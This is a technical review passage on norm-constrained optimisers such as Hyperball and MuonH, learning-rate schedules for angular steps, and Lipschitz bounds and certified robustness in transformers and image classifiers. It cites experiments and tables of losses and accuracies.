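HyperTransfer gives conditions under which an ordinary optimiser and its Hyperball version produce the same loss at every step. The loss must be scale-invariant in the constrained matrices, and both runs must start from the same weights and see the same data in the same order. Let R be the sphere's radius, and let s be the norm that the weights would have in the ordinary run. The Hyperball run multiplies each gradient by R/s before adding it to the momentum, so that old and new gradients have the same relative importance as in the ordinary run. It then uses the learning rate

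η_H = η‖u‖ / ((1 − ηλ)s).

For example, let the ordinary weights be (2, 0) and the update (0, −1), with η = 0.2 and λ = 0.5. The ordinary step gives (1.8, 0.2). On the unit circle, η_H is 0.2/(0.9 × 2), or 0.111, and the step from (1, 0) gives (1, 0.111), which points in the same direction as (1.8, 0.2). The Hyperball run can calculate s during training, so it doesn't need a reference run. The proof also covers Adam, and an inverse method makes the ordinary optimiser imitate Hyperball.

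Yuan and colleagues tested this on a 124-million-parameter model trained on 3 billion tokens, with normalisation added after every constrained matrix to make the loss exactly scale-invariant. With separately tuned learning rates, Muon reached a loss of 3.213 and MuonH 3.210, and each could be made to match the other to within about 0.0001. MuonH therefore kept a small advantage even though the norm of these matrices cannot affect the network's output, so the constraint could help only by changing how their directions evolved.

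Without scale invariance, dividing a gradient by a constant no longer gives the gradient at another norm. HyperTransfer+ therefore computes the gradient at the rescaled weights (s/R)W, where the ordinary optimiser would compute it. The two runs then stay aligned for any loss, provided that one also measures the loss at the rescaled weights. On a standard version of the same model, the tuned runs had these final validation losses:

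| Final learning rate as a fraction of its peak | Muon | MuonH |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.217 | 3.212 |
| 0.047 | – | 3.221 |
| 0.1 | 3.238 | 3.238 |

MuonH's advantage depends on where the schedule ends. When the learning rate decayed to 10% of its peak, MuonH had no advantage over Muon. However, Muon's weights grew during training, so its angular step fell to an average of 4.7% of its peak, while MuonH's fell only to 10%. When Yuan and colleagues let MuonH's learning rate fall to 4.7% too, its loss dropped by 0.017. This matched the two methods' angular steps at the end of training but not throughout the schedule, so the result alone doesn't show that the constraint helped.

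Muon imitated the improved MuonH run to within 0.00003, and the MuonH run that decayed to zero to within 0.0003. However, the inverse method computes Muon's gradients with a copy of the weights rescaled to the sphere, so the gradients are still taken at a fixed norm even if the stored weights grow. The imitating runs also copied the learning rate that the target run used for its unconstrained parameters. Liu and colleagues' experiment changed only the learning rate, so it is better evidence that an ordinary network does not need the constraint.

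Yuan and colleagues also tried both directions of HyperTransfer on a 500-million-parameter model trained on 70 billion tokens. The imitating runs again stayed close to their targets.

### The best schedule for rotation

If the angular step determines the loss, the next problem is how to distribute rotation over a run of fixed length. Graldi and colleagues studied this in November 2026 for noisy gradient steps on a sphere. Let M be the sum of the step coefficients, and let ωₖ be the fraction of M used at step k of T. Their bound on how far the final expected loss is above the minimum is

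D²/(2M) + ½(1 + θ)G²MC,

where D is the initial angular distance from the minimum, G limits the size of the noisy gradients, and θ is the angular radius of the region that contains the run. The shape of the schedule affects only

C = ω_T + Σ ωₖ² / (ωₖ₊₁ + … + ω_T),

with the sum running over all steps before the last. A large step is expensive if little rotation remains after it, because later steps then have less chance to correct its noise. With the best M, the bound is proportional to √C.

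The schedule with the smallest C is unique and approaches linear decay to zero as T grows. C is about 4/T for linear decay and about 11.5/T for a constant schedule of 20,000 steps, which makes the constant schedule's bound 1.7 times as large. The theory assumes that updates are tangent and that the loss curves upwards along every shortest arc within the region. Neither assumption generally holds for language models trained with Adam or Muon, so the experiments matter more than the proof.

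Graldi and colleagues compared linear decay with cosine decay and with WSD (warm-up, stable, decay), which holds the learning rate constant for most of training and then lowers it. They trained models with 124 million parameters for 20,000 steps and models with 720 million for 16,000 steps. They tuned the peak rate for each schedule and repeated the chosen runs with three seeds. With Hyperball, linear and cosine decay gave similar losses and beat WSD. Without Hyperball, WSD beat cosine decay, and on the larger model with Muon it also slightly beat linear decay. The reversal occurs because ordinary weights rotate more slowly as their norm grows, even while WSD holds the learning rate constant. *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction of Weight Vectors* (Hägele, Hernández-Cano and colleagues, 2026) had already reported that linear decay beats WSD on the sphere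 and gave the same explanation.

An ordinary optimiser can also follow the best rotation schedule if its learning rate accounts for weight growth. Suppose updates are perpendicular to the weights, there is no weight decay, and the angular step falls linearly from 0.02 radians to zero over 20,000 steps. The norm then grows 3.8-fold, so the learning rate has to rise by 71% over the first 37% of training before it falls. Graldi and colleagues calculated such schedules for Adam and Muon before training, using a model of how each matrix's norm would grow. The measured rotation followed the intended decline, and the final loss was lower than with linear, cosine or WSD schedules for all three seeds.

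Hyperball removes the weight-decay setting, but this makes the choice of learning-rate schedule more important. Xiao and colleagues decayed MuonH's learning rate as 1 − (t/T)^0.4, which takes it to 60% of its initial value after a tenth of training and to 24% after half. With this schedule, MuonH reached a validation loss of 3.28 in 3,150 steps, 25 fewer than with another fast-decaying schedule. However, some fast-decaying schedules that helped early in training left MuonH substantially behind ordinary Muon at the end.

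### What the constraint still offers

The matching experiments weaken the claim that a fixed norm improves the final loss, but they support Wen and colleagues' practical case for fixing the norm. In Wen and colleagues' sweeps over width and depth, the best learning rate varied less under Hyperball than under weight decay. A possible reason, based on the equilibrium formula, is that the angular step under weight decay depends on both the learning rate and the decay, so a rule for adjusting one to a larger model can fail if the other is wrong. Hyperball has no decay to tune, and its learning rate sets the angular step directly.

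Hägele and colleagues provide independent support with an optimiser that keeps the direction of each matrix on a Frobenius sphere and learns separate gains for its rows and columns. The best learning rate for the matrices stayed nearly the same as they made a 181-million-parameter model wider, deeper or both, though for depth they also scaled down the output of each layer. Omitting the usual warm-up lowered the loss.

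Imitating Hyperball with a schedule is more complicated. When Yuan and colleagues made Muon follow MuonH, different matrices needed different peak learning rates and long warm-ups. They also give a rule that sets the learning rate from the current norms:

η = aR / (‖u‖ + aλR),

where R is the current norm of the weights and a is the desired update-to-weight ratio after decay. This needs no reference run, but it measures the same norms as Hyperball and leaves the weights free to grow. Without decay, the learning rate would have to grow with them, so over a long run it is simpler to rescale the weights.

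The angular step does not explain every improvement in these methods. On the 181-million-parameter model, fixing the norms lowered the loss for both Adam and Muon, and adding the trainable gains lowered it further. Using gains for both rows and columns worked best. The gains don't let the network represent anything new, so their benefit must come from learning these magnitudes separately from the directions.

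### The consequence for tangent steps

Removing the radial component of an update before Hyperball's projection can improve the result only if that component was large enough to change the angle noticeably. Hägele and colleagues removed the radial component from the gradient on their sphere, and it "made no measurable difference". But they removed it before the optimiser applied momentum and the matrix sign, so the final update could still have had a small radial component. Their result agrees with An and colleagues' comparison of MuonH and MACRO, which had no clear winner.

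In Wen and colleagues' noise model, the radial part of the update matters little for Muon with ηλ = 0.002 and μ = 0.95. The cosine between the update and the weights is at most about 0.19 in magnitude, which shortens the angular step by about 2%, and a slightly higher learning rate would make up for that. The radial part matters more for AdamW with very slow momentum (μ = 0.999, ηλ = 0.0004), where the cosine is −0.53 and the angular step is about 15% shorter. This fits Zhu and colleagues' finding that transporting the momentum helped only when the momentum was slow.

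The argument does not extend to orthogonal matrices. For a square matrix on the Stiefel manifold, just over half of the independent directions of movement violate the constraint, and only one of them is radial. The others change the ratios between singular values, which generally affects the loss. A large part of an ordinary update can therefore point off the manifold, as in the 2×2 example where projection erased a whole Muon step.

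## How much constraint can a network bear, and what guarantee does it give?

A learning-rate schedule can reproduce most of the effect of a fixed weight norm on the loss, but limiting the weights can also guarantee something about the finished network, which a schedule cannot. If each layer can stretch the difference between two inputs only by a known factor, the whole network has a known limit too. This limit gives useful guarantees for image classifiers, but the limits that researchers have enforced so far on language models that perform well are too large to guarantee anything. The same constraints do keep the training of these language models stable.

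### How layer norms multiply

A function f has Lipschitz bound L if ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖ for all inputs x and y. For a weight matrix, the smallest such L is the spectral norm. If g follows f, then

‖g(f(x)) − g(f(y))‖ ≤ L_g‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L_g L_f‖x − y‖,

so the bounds of successive layers multiply. Common activation functions such as ReLU have a bound of one and add nothing. With 24 layers of spectral norm 2, the bound is 2²⁴, or about 17 million. With norms of 1.1 it is about 10, and with norms of 1 it stays at 1.

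Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, explain how such a bound becomes a certificate for a classifier, which gives each class a score and picks the highest. If the input moves by a distance δ, the vector of scores moves by at most Lδ. The gap between the two highest scores shrinks fastest when one falls as much as the other rises, and then it shrinks by √2·Lδ. The prediction therefore can't change within a distance of

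margin / (√2·L),

where the margin is the gap between the two highest scores. A margin of 10 certifies a distance of 7 if L = 1, but only 0.0000004 if L is 17 million. The certificate guarantees that the prediction is stable, not that it is right.

A small L doesn't by itself guarantee a large certified distance. Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026) note in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* that any function with bound L is a rescaled version of one with bound 1. Dividing all the scores by L gives a network with bound 1 and the same predictions, but it also divides the margins by L, so the certified distance doesn't change.

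The same products limit the effect of a weight update. Changing W by ΔW moves the layer's output by at most ‖ΔW‖ times the length of its input, and each later layer can multiply that change by at most its own bound. Thinking Machines propose using such bounds to divide the learning rate among layers.

### Why a standard transformer has no bound

Attention has no finite Lipschitz bound, however small its weight matrices, because the input determines both the values being averaged and the weight each one gets. Take three tokens with the one-dimensional values 0, a and −a, and set all the attention matrices to 1. The first token gives all three equal weight, so its output is 0. If its value rises from 0 to a small ε, it gives a more weight than −a, and its output becomes about ε(1 + 2a²)/3. The slope grows without limit as a increases, from 67 at a = 10 to 6,667 at a = 100.

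Attention does have a Lipschitz bound if the inputs stay within a fixed region. Castin, Ablin and Peyré show in *How Smooth Is Attention?* that this bound grows no faster than √n for a sequence of n tokens, up to a constant factor. Another remedy is to replace the product of query and key with a negative squared distance. According to *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), this makes the bound independent of the inputs' magnitude, but not of the sequence length.

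Layer normalisation also has no bound on how much it can magnify the difference between two inputs, because it divides by the spread of a vector's entries. For every positive t, it maps (t, −t) to (1, −1) and (−t, t) to (−1, 1), so it magnifies the difference between these inputs by 1/t, which grows without limit as t approaches 0.

The bound for residual connections grows quickly with depth. Each connection adds a block's output to its input, x + block(x), so a block with bound 1, which stretches nothing, gives a connection with bound 2. These bounds multiply, so 24 connections again give a bound of 2^24, or about 17 million.

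Newhouse and colleagues changed all three components for their transformers. They removed the normalisation layers and replaced the residual sum with a weighted average,

(1 − 1/N)·x + (1/N)·block(x),

where N is the number of connections. If every block has bound 1, so does the average. If every block has bound 2, 24 connections give only 2.7. In attention, they divided the products of queries and keys by their dimension d instead of the usual √d. The attention operation then has bound

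max(1, ‖v‖·max(‖q‖, ‖k‖)),

where ‖q‖, ‖k‖ and ‖v‖ are the largest root-mean-square sizes of the queries, keys and values. This is 1 as long as none of them exceeds 1.

### Transformers with an enforced bound

A small transformer can bear a tight Lipschitz bound. Newhouse and colleagues trained a 2-million-parameter transformer with a bound below 2 to predict the next character in Shakespeare's works. It reached 60% accuracy and a validation loss of 1.29, compared with 1.47 for a public baseline that was larger and trained for longer. However, the baseline may have been poorly tuned, and it used AdamW instead of Muon. Relaxing the bound to about 6 lowered the constrained model's loss to 1.20.

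The same approach worked much less well on web text. The next table shows results for 145-million-parameter models that Newhouse and colleagues built from the nanoGPT speedrun, a benchmark for fast training. They limited the norm of every weight matrix with methods including the soft cap and spectral normalisation. LipsFormer is an earlier design that normalises the weights only at the start of training, and Modula is a training library.

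| Model | Norm limit per matrix | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens (billions) | Accuracy | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speedrun baseline | none | none | 0.7 | 39.4% | 148,480 |
| Modula baseline | none | none | 0.7 | 37.4% | 1,464 |
| LipsFormer | none | 10¹³⁰ | 0.7 | 30.1% | 61 |
| Spectral normalisation | 1 | 10 | 0.7 | 21.2% | 14 |
| Soft cap | 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 0.7 | 36.5% | 292 |
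| Spectral normalisation | 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 2.8 | 39.5% | 160 |

The model with a bound of 10 had a loss of 5.05 (perplexity 156), compared with 3.28 (perplexity 27) for the speedrun baseline. Matching the baseline required a bound of 10²⁶⁴ and four times as many training tokens.

The bound rises so fast because a looser norm limit also lets the activations grow. With a limit of 16, a feed-forward block can in the worst case increase the activations about tenfold, even after the weighted average. The attention bound grows with the square of the activation size, so each attention layer contributes a larger factor than the one before, and the exponent of the total bound grows roughly with the square of the depth.

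Better formulas would lower the bound only a little. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) proves a sharp Lipschitz constant for softmax, the function that turns attention scores into weights. Even if this halved the bound for each of the 12 attention layers, the total would fall by a factor of about 4,000, from 10²⁶⁴ to just above 10²⁶⁰.

Nevertheless, the constrained models trained stably without layer normalisation or the usual caps on attention and output scores, whereas the same architecture diverged without weight constraints.

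### Small activations under an enormous bound

On a batch of 393,000 tokens, no activation in the model with the bound of 10²⁶⁴ exceeded 160. This is compatible with the bound, which could be reached only if every layer stretched its input by its maximum factor. For that to happen, each layer's output must point in the direction that the next layer stretches most. For example, diag(2, 0.5) and diag(0.5, 2) both have spectral norm 2, but applying one after the other leaves every vector unchanged. Alternating them for 24 layers gives a calculated bound of 17 million, although the true Lipschitz constant is 1.

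Random matrices behave similarly. A large square matrix of independent Gaussian entries with spectral norm 2 leaves the length of a typical vector about the same. According to random matrix theory, the product of 24 such matrices stretches a vector by a factor of only about 8 at most. Training partly aligns successive layers, so the largest stretch of a real network should lie between this figure and the product of the norms.

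Small activations don't prove that the network is insensitive, though. The function sin(1000x) never exceeds 1, but its slope reaches 1,000. The batch also contained ordinary text, but an adversary would search for unusual inputs.

Comparing with the baseline's 148,480 also exaggerates the effect of the constraint, because the speedrun baseline squares the output of its ReLU activations and the constrained models use a function that doesn't square. Squaring turns an ordinary value of 385 into about 148,000. The Modula baseline, which has no weight constraint either, peaked at 1,464.

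### A robustness test with equal accuracy

Newhouse and colleagues also tested whether a smaller Lipschitz bound makes a network harder to fool. They trained two small image classifiers on CIFAR-10, one with Muon and the soft cap and the other with AdamW and weight decay. Both classified about 45% of unaltered images correctly, but the Muon network had a Lipschitz bound of 15.2 and the AdamW network had one of 7,618.8. The researchers then altered 2,000 test images to cause errors, allowing progressively larger changes.

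The constrained network was more accurate than the baseline under large changes to the images. It gave the correct class a lower probability on unaltered images, but this probability fell slowly as the attacks grew stronger, while the baseline's fell sharply.

The two bounds use root-mean-square size, and for 3,072 input values and 10 scores they correspond to about 0.87 and 435 in Euclidean length. A margin of 1 would therefore certify a distance of 0.82 for the constrained network and 0.0016 for the baseline, so the baseline would need margins 500 times as large for the same guarantee. Since the networks also differ in their optimiser, the test doesn't show how much of the robustness comes from the cap. An attack also can't prove that a network is robust, because a stronger one might find more weaknesses.

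### Larger networks with useful certificates

The largest networks with useful certificates are image classifiers without attention. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) trained models with 1 and 2 billion parameters and a bound of 1. Every weight matrix in the main part of the network is square and orthogonal, so it preserves lengths. Shifts move information between neighbouring parts of the image and also preserve lengths. The product of the norms is therefore a much tighter bound than in a network whose layers sometimes stretch and sometimes shrink.

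The optimiser keeps the matrices orthogonal by projecting the gradient onto the tangent space, applying a version of Adam, and multiplying the weights by a truncated exponential series. Larger steps use more terms of the series, and steps of Frobenius norm 1 or more use the full exponential. As with Pion, the truncation errors accumulate in the weights, so the optimiser also projects each matrix to the nearest orthogonal one after every pass through the data.

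On ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes, the 2-billion-parameter model classified 57.0% of the test images correctly. It was correct and certified for 41.2% of them at a distance of 36/255, or about 0.14. That is a very small change, equivalent to altering one colour value of one pixel by 14% of its range. At a distance of 1, a separately trained model of the same size was correct and certified for 22.4%.

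BRONet, an earlier network with 86 million parameters, certified 37.6% at the smaller distance, or 40.7% with additional computer-generated training images. LipNeXt's gain from 23 times as many parameters is modest, although it didn't use generated images. Its efficiency is more impressive, since the version with 1 billion parameters took 8.9 minutes per pass through the data, compared with 10.5 for BRONet.

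A norm limit also affects which activation functions work well. A ReLU network can compute the absolute value as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), but its two weight matrices then each have norm √2. The product of the norms is 2, although the absolute value has slope 1. If both norms are limited to 1, the network can compute only half the absolute value. LipNeXt avoids this problem by applying the absolute value directly to some of its activations. Brau and colleagues cite proofs that 1-Lipschitz networks with suitable activations or residual connections can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function with a single output. The constraint itself therefore doesn't cause the low accuracy when the target function is already 1-Lipschitz, but training still has to find a good approximation with a large margin.

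Furuya and colleagues prove a similar result for transformers, using attention that works like a step of gradient descent, subtracting a multiple η of the attention average instead of adding it. In the example with tokens 0, a and −a, if the context stays fixed, the slope is 1 − 2ηa²/3, which lies between −1/3 and 1 for any η up to 2/a². However, the largest safe η depends on the size of the tokens, and the bound of 1 applies only to changes in one token while its context stays fixed. The bound for changes in the context is finite but can grow with depth.

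In October 2026, Brau and colleagues knew of no transformer with certified distances comparable to those of convolutional networks, and they considered Lipschitz transformers more useful for stable training than for certification.

A certificate can be false even when the theorem behind it is sound, because the code may underestimate a norm. Brau and colleagues describe an attack on the software for GloRo, an earlier certification method. The software certified 98.42% of a set of handwritten digits at a distance of 1.58, but most of them had adversarial examples within that distance. They recommend methods such as Gram iteration, which approaches the spectral norm from above and so, unlike power iteration, does not underestimate it.

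### Different constraints for different layers

If a tight constraint on every layer reduces accuracy too much, a designer can reserve it for the layers that need it most. Kirato Yoshihara's *Different Layers, Different Manifolds* tested this in June 2026 by using manifold Muon on a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model, combining the Stiefel manifold with a looser set called DGram.

A matrix W is in the DGram set if WᵀW is diagonal. Its columns are perpendicular, as on the Stiefel manifold, but they can have any length. Every such matrix is a Stiefel matrix with rescaled columns, and its singular values are the lengths of its columns. For example, diag(2, 0.5) is in the DGram set but not on the Stiefel manifold.

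| Attention matrices | Feed-forward matrices | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Stiefel | DGram | 3.3544 |
| Stiefel | Stiefel | 3.3679 |
| Unconstrained | Unconstrained | 3.3855 |
| DGram | Stiefel | unstable |
| DGram | DGram | unstable |

The conference abstract of *Different Layers, Different Manifolds* describes the last two runs as diverging, while the full paper calls them "unstable", a broader term that also covers runs whose loss rises well above its best value and doesn't recover. In both runs, the largest singular value of the attention matrices grew explosively.

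Yoshihara's explanation is that large attention weights saturate the softmax. The score between two tokens is the product of a query and a key, so doubling both the query and key matrices quadruples the gap between scores. For two tokens with a score gap of 1, the softmax gives weights of 0.73 and 0.27, and its derivative is 0.20. At a gap of 4 the derivative is 0.018, and at a gap of 16 it is about 0.0000001. Nearly all the attention weight then falls on a single token, and almost no gradient reaches the query and key matrices to correct this. In a feed-forward layer, the activation function applies to each value separately, so one large value doesn't suppress the others. Singular values also grew in the feed-forward layers, but training stayed stable.

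This account is plausible, but its supporting proof is weak. The proof shows that Stiefel weights keep the softmax derivative above some positive number if the inputs are bounded. But with GPT-2's dimensions and normalised inputs, scores can still range from −96 to 96 and the guaranteed minimum derivative is about 10⁻⁸⁵, so Stiefel weights also permit complete saturation. The measured growth of the singular values is better evidence for the account.

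The way the optimiser returned weights to the DGram set may also have contributed. The paper's formula replaces W = UΣVᵀ with UVᵀΣ. Under the usual convention, Σ lists the singular values from largest to smallest, so the first column always ends up longest. A correct retraction would leave any matrix already in the set unchanged, but this formula turns diag(1, 1.1), which is in the set, into diag(1.1, 1). If the code follows the formula literally, an update that should lengthen one column can lengthen another instead. However, the same formula did no visible harm in the feed-forward layers.

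The experiment has other limitations. All runs used the same learning rate and the same random seed, and the best combination beat the all-Stiefel run by only 0.0135, which a different seed might reverse. Weight decay might have stopped the growth, but the DGram matrices had none. Many newer models normalise their queries and keys, which blocks this route to saturation, so the results may not apply to them.

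The Stiefel constraint on attention was also looser than it sounds. The model stores the query, key and value matrices on top of one another as a single matrix, and the constraint applies to the whole:

W_QᵀW_Q + W_KᵀW_K + W_VᵀW_V = I.

The singular values of each part can therefore lie anywhere between 0 and 1. For these three matrices, the experiment supports an upper limit on the spectral norm more than strict orthogonality.

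### What a trainable gain can absorb

A constraint reduces what a network can represent only if no other parameter can make up for it. As Wen and colleagues argue, fixing a matrix's Frobenius norm need not have this effect, because the trainable gains before the matrix can make up for its fixed overall scale.

The argument applies directly only to matrices that follow a gain. The attention output matrix does not follow one, and the query, key and value matrices usually share one vector of gains, which can't correct their three norms independently. Additional gains, such as those in query and key normalisation, can restore some of this freedom.

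For orthogonal matrices, the argument fails even in the ideal case. The gains rescale each column of W separately, which doesn't change the angles between columns, so an orthogonal matrix with gains can represent any matrix with perpendicular columns but no others. For example, it can't represent the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), whose columns are 45 degrees apart. In general, a matrix with singular value decomposition UΣVᵀ scales its inputs separately along each column of V, while the gains scale them only along the coordinate axes. An n×n orthogonal matrix with n gains has n(n + 1)/2 degrees of freedom, about half of the n² in an unconstrained matrix. A full symmetric positive-definite gain matrix would restore the missing degrees of freedom, but it is as large as the weight matrix.

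This also changes how to interpret Yoshihara's experiment. In GPT-2, trainable gains precede both the combined query-key-value matrix and the first feed-forward matrix. A Stiefel matrix with these gains is exactly a DGram matrix, so for these layers the two constraints allow the same functions and differ only in how fast the scale can change. AdamW trained the gains with a peak learning rate of 0.0006, while Muon trained the DGram matrices with a peak rate of 0.02. The failures with DGram attention are therefore better evidence about training speed than about what attention needs to represent.

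The gains preserve the network's expressivity when the norm of W is fixed, but they also remove the guarantee, because a layer whose gains can grow can still amplify its input by any factor. To get a Lipschitz bound, a designer must also limit the gains and change the normalisation, and the network can then no longer recover some of the functions that the weight constraint excludes.
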